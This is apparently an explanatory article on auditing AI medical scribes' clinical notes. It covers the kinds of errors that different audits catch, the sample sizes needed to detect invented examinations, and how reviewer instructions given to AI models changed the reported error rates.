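| Error | Is every field full? | Does the chart agree with itself? | Does it agree with independent evidence? |
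|---|---|---|---|
| "fsdf" as the reason for a drug | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| Normal left foot after an amputation | Passes | Caught if the chart records the amputation | Caught |
| "Sinusitis" in the order and the note for a patient with a cold | Passes | Passes | Caught if another doctor assesses the patient |
| Normal ears that nobody examined | Passes | Passes | Caught by an observer, but not by audio |
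| ECG recorded as done when it was only booked | Passes | Caught if the auditor looks for the tracing | Caught by a recording |
| "Stopping dobutamine", copied after staff restarted it | Passes | Caught if the auditor checks the drug record | Caught at the bedside |
| A kidney disease that the patient mentioned and nobody recorded | Passes if no field asks | Passes if no other note mentions it | Caught by a recording |

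Checking whether fields are filled in catches none of these errors, and it made the veterans' alcohol screening look far better than it was. Hospitals probably use this audit so much because it is the cheapest.

Checking a chart for internal contradictions misses false notes that are consistent with the rest of the chart. Medicare's reviews of whether notes supported the bills had the same limitation.

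Audit logs, which few of Medicare's contractors used, can settle some cases that the text alone can't. A log could show that a doctor recorded an examination before the patient arrived, or signed a long draft four seconds after opening it, but not whether a doctor who kept the draft open for five minutes was reading it.

Audits against independent evidence catch the most false entries, but each kind of evidence has gaps. A clinician's note about the same visit is an unreliable standard for checking a scribe's note. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the visit transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two public collections that researchers often use as the correct answer. They averaged 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and most were missing facts. AI models did the checking under a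 demanding standard, so the exact numbers are debatable. In an audit against such notes, a scribe that left out the same facts as the clinician would score well, and one that included them might lose points.

### How many notes to check

Checking notes against recordings is slow, so auditors work with samples, and a small sample can easily miss a serious fault. Suppose a scribe invents an examination in 2 percent of notes. The chance that 50 randomly chosen notes are all free of this fault is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so an audit of 50 notes has only a 64 percent chance of including at least one example. The auditor would need about 149 notes to raise that chance to 95 percent.

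If the audit finds nothing, the fault may still be fairly common. When none of *n* notes shows a fault, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 50 notes that is 6 percent, so a clinic with 1,000 visits a month could pass the audit and still have about 60 invented examinations a month.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If reviewers catch only a third, as the physicians in the message experiment did, the chance that an audit of 50 notes finds a fault present in 2 percent of notes drops from 64 to about 28 percent. The upper bound on the fault rate after an audit that finds no faults rises from 6 to about 18 percent.

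Auditors can catch more false entries by choosing which notes to check than by checking more notes. Suppose a tenth of all visits are by telephone, and the scribe invents an examination in one out of five of those notes and in no others. The overall rate is again 2 percent, so a random sample of 50 notes may well miss the problem. But a sample of 15 telephone notes has a 96 percent chance of including at least one invented examination. An evaluation of four scribes at an Oxford NHS trust, which Fox and colleagues cite in their census, supports this approach, because it found that accuracy depended more on the type of clinical work than on the product.

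### The reviewer's instructions set the error rate

Two auditors can read the same notes and report very different error rates. Fox and colleagues measured this by having models re-review 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes in their census. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The new instruction was to uphold it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

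| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of errors that Claude Opus 5 upheld from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. The change reversed 902 decisions to reject an error and no decisions to uphold one. When given the same instruction, GPT-5.5 found an error in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did.

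The reviewers' instructions affected some kinds of error much more than others. Reviewers told to reject complaints about anything defensible upheld 4 percent of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the reviewer given the other instruction upheld 88 percent. Omissions are also harder to prove than inventions, so differences between reviewers could explain part of the disagreement among published studies about how often scribes omit things.

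Neither rate can be taken as the true one. Two clinicians reviewed 13 of the possible errors that the models had rated important but rejected. Without knowing how the models had judged them, the clinicians found all 13 to be real, which suggests the original census counted too few errors. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever claim they were shown. A better test would have included some claims that were clearly wrong.

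Adding reviewers doesn't remove the problem. The census paper cites a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real and agreed only slightly more than chance would explain (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Scores for overall quality can be even less consistent. When two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes on a widely used scale, their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

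Vendors can therefore report a low error rate without hiding anything. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2 to 9.1 percent when reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Accepting an inference may be fair for "likely viral" after a patient describes a cold, but it would be a bad choice for "lungs clear", which a model could also reasonably infer even though nobody listened to the chest.

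A hospital buying an AI scribe should ask for the exact instructions reviewers followed when counting errors, including whether an inference counts as supported and whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing. It should also ask whether the error rate is a share of notes or of sentences, whether reviewers had the recording, and whether they read the draft or the version a clinician had already corrected. Without those answers, it can't compare one vendor's 5 percent error rate with another's 30 percent.

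Even a comparison under one standard may not show which product is best. In the census, the share of possible errors that reviewers upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best under the original instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the new one. The other two scribes also swapped ranks. A buyer's safest course is to write the instructions before seeing any results, then test every product on the same recordings from its own clinics, including enough telephone visits and noisy rooms to reveal the faults it most needs to find.
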